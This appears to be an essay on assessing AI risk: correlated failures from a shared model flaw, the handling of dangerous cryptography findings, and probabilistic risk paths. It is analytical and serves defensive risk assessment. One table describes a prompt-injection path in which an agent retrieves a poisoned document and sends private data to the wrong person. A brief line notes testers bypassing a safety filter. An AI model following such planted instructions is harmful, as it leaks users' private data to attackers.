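Imagine that 1,000 companies use the model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs €1 million. Each company estimates its expected loss at €10,000 a year. If a single flaw causes all the faults, however, the companies fail together. Banks and repair staff can't help everyone at once, so suppose the cost for each company rises to €3 million:

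| | Separate faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all 1,000 companies fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Cost of each failure | €1 million | €3 million |
| Expected loss per company per year | €10,000 | €30,000 |

Every company estimated its own 1% chance correctly but understated the loss by two-thirds. Examining its own agents more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the error depends on what the other 999 companies use.

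Deployment still affects how far the damage spreads. Wu and colleagues found that the scaffold strongly affects how many attacks a model resists, so a flaw in the model would not harm every customer equally. A provider can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. If only 1% of customers receive a new version at first, a fault that appears quickly affects ten companies instead of 1,000. A company can also have another developer's model check the payment agent's work, though this helps less if the two models share training data or if one was distilled from the other.

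### Scoring research as an operation

A supporter of operation-centric assessment could reply that research and internal use are operations too. A laboratory has staff, tools, networks and safeguards that an assessor can examine whether or not the model has customers. This reply is largely right, and it would correct the mistake of treating an unreleased model as if it had no deployment context.

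For research into cryptography, an assessor could ask:

- Which algorithms may the model attack, and on which computers?
- Who can see the results, and who has to be told about a serious one?
- What would make the researchers stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that these models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

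The US government is considering rules for the same work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that the NSA may require security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at significant findings. It may also want to limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses. The story's unnamed sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had, but reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

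Officials are therefore already judging some models before deployment, but outsiders can't see what standard they apply. The NSA has the expertise to act as the competent third party that SORA requires for high assurance. But it also breaks codes, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government on this subject, and that cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk.

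Research is also harder to describe in advance than a drone flight, because researchers can't list the weaknesses a model will find the way the surveyors can list the roofs they want to photograph. They could plan for the worst plausible finding and decide before they start how to handle it.

A score based only on possible harm would also always favour a pause. Cancelling the surveyors' flight removes the danger it poses to people below, but if researchers stop looking for a weakness, somebody else can still find it. Anthropic and OpenAI make this point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Soghoian also considers it unwise and futile to tell AI companies to stop such research. The companies have an interest in fewer restrictions, but the argument is sound when rivals have similar models. An assessment of this research should therefore count the benefit of warning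 defenders early.

It should also allow for discovery elsewhere. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hostile state steals the finding and an independent 8% chance that it makes the same discovery itself. The chance that it obtains the finding in at least one of these ways is

1 − 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.098

or about 10%. Perfect security at the laboratory would reduce this only to 8%. Replacing the vulnerable algorithms protects people in both cases.

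The other risks have similar limits:

| Risk | What assessing the developer's work can improve | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings | Who sees them, how staff store them, when defenders hear | A leak, or the same discovery elsewhere |
| Stolen weights | Staff access, limits on outgoing data, detection of theft | Copies a thief already has |
| Open weights | Testing before release, and the decision to publish | Anything that users do with their copies |
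| Distillation | Checks on accounts, limits on unusual use | Answers that others have already collected |
| Shared flaws | Varied tests, updates in stages, a quick way back to the old version | Harm done before anyone finds the flaw |

Most of the useful measures apply before the weights or knowledge leave the developer. An operation-centric assessment needs someone in charge of the operation, and after they leave, no single organisation is in charge of every copy. The developer's decision to train, store or publish a model is therefore the last chance for one assessment to cover all its later uses.

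### Tracing a path from ability to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment can include what happens after that point. Engineers use it for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. They break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors using their version look for ways a model's abilities, knowledge or access could lead to harm in society.

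Each path has six parts. The middle column below gives an example from the paper, about an AI system that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The last column applies the same parts to the December findings:

| Part of the path | Poisoned document | Cryptographic weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system can add outside documents to its collection | The model is very good at mathematics |
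| First hazard | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions | The model finds a weakness in a widely used algorithm |
| Intermediate step | The system stores the document | A hostile state obtains the finding and builds an attack |
| How the risk spreads | An agent retrieves the document during ordinary work and follows the instructions | Many organisations use the same algorithm |
| Final hazard | The agent sends private data to the wrong person | The attacker can read or forge payment messages |
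| Where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security | The economy and public institutions |

Assessors can work forwards from an ability or backwards from a harm. Working backwards helps them find risks that a list of deployments would leave out. For example, an assessor who starts with forged payment messages has to ask how an attacker could produce them, and one way is to exploit a weakness that somebody found with an unreleased model.

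The next step is to estimate how likely the whole path is. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Because the finding already exists, the path has three uncertain steps:

P(severe harm) = P(state obtains finding) × P(working attack in time | obtains finding) × P(severe harm | working attack)

"In time" means before most organisations have replaced the algorithm. Take the 10% from the earlier example, and suppose the other two probabilities are 10% and 30%:

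0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

or about one in 333. The calculation is most useful for comparing safeguards. Perfect laboratory security would cut the first probability to 8% and the total to one in 417. If organisations replaced the algorithm quickly enough to cut the second probability from 10% to 2%, the total would fall to one in 1,667. On these invented figures, defenders should worry more about slow replacement than about theft.

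However, the result is very sensitive to the estimates. If all three are three times too low, the true figure is one in 12, and if they are three times too high, it is one in 9,000. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Likelihood has nine bands, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and severity has six, from minor harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The overall score is the highest level on any path, so adding harmless paths doesn't lower it.

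The estimates can draw on tests, past events and expert judgement. In one example from the paper, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can use that result as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembles the path. For new kinds of harm there may be no relevant data, and the estimate then rests mainly on judgement. Assessors on a team first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the assessors compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that still seems well justified.

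Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and that estimates for rare events are hard to validate. Assessors may also lack access to a closed model, or have a reason to want a low score. Experts who reviewed the method liked how it breaks complicated scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. When the paper came out, the workbook for carrying out an assessment was an early version in its first user tests, and there was no evidence yet that its scores predicted harm.

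Even so, including a disputed estimate is better than leaving the path out. Assessors have to record the assumptions and evidence behind each step, so someone who thinks 10% is too low can change it and recalculate.

Shared flaws are also difficult to assess with this method. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a path in which careless developers use a model to write insecure code, automated attacks exploit it, and the same weaknesses appear across critical infrastructure. An assessor can describe this path, but estimating its likelihood requires knowing how often different systems would fail together. The paper lists methods for modelling such failures among the most important research priorities.
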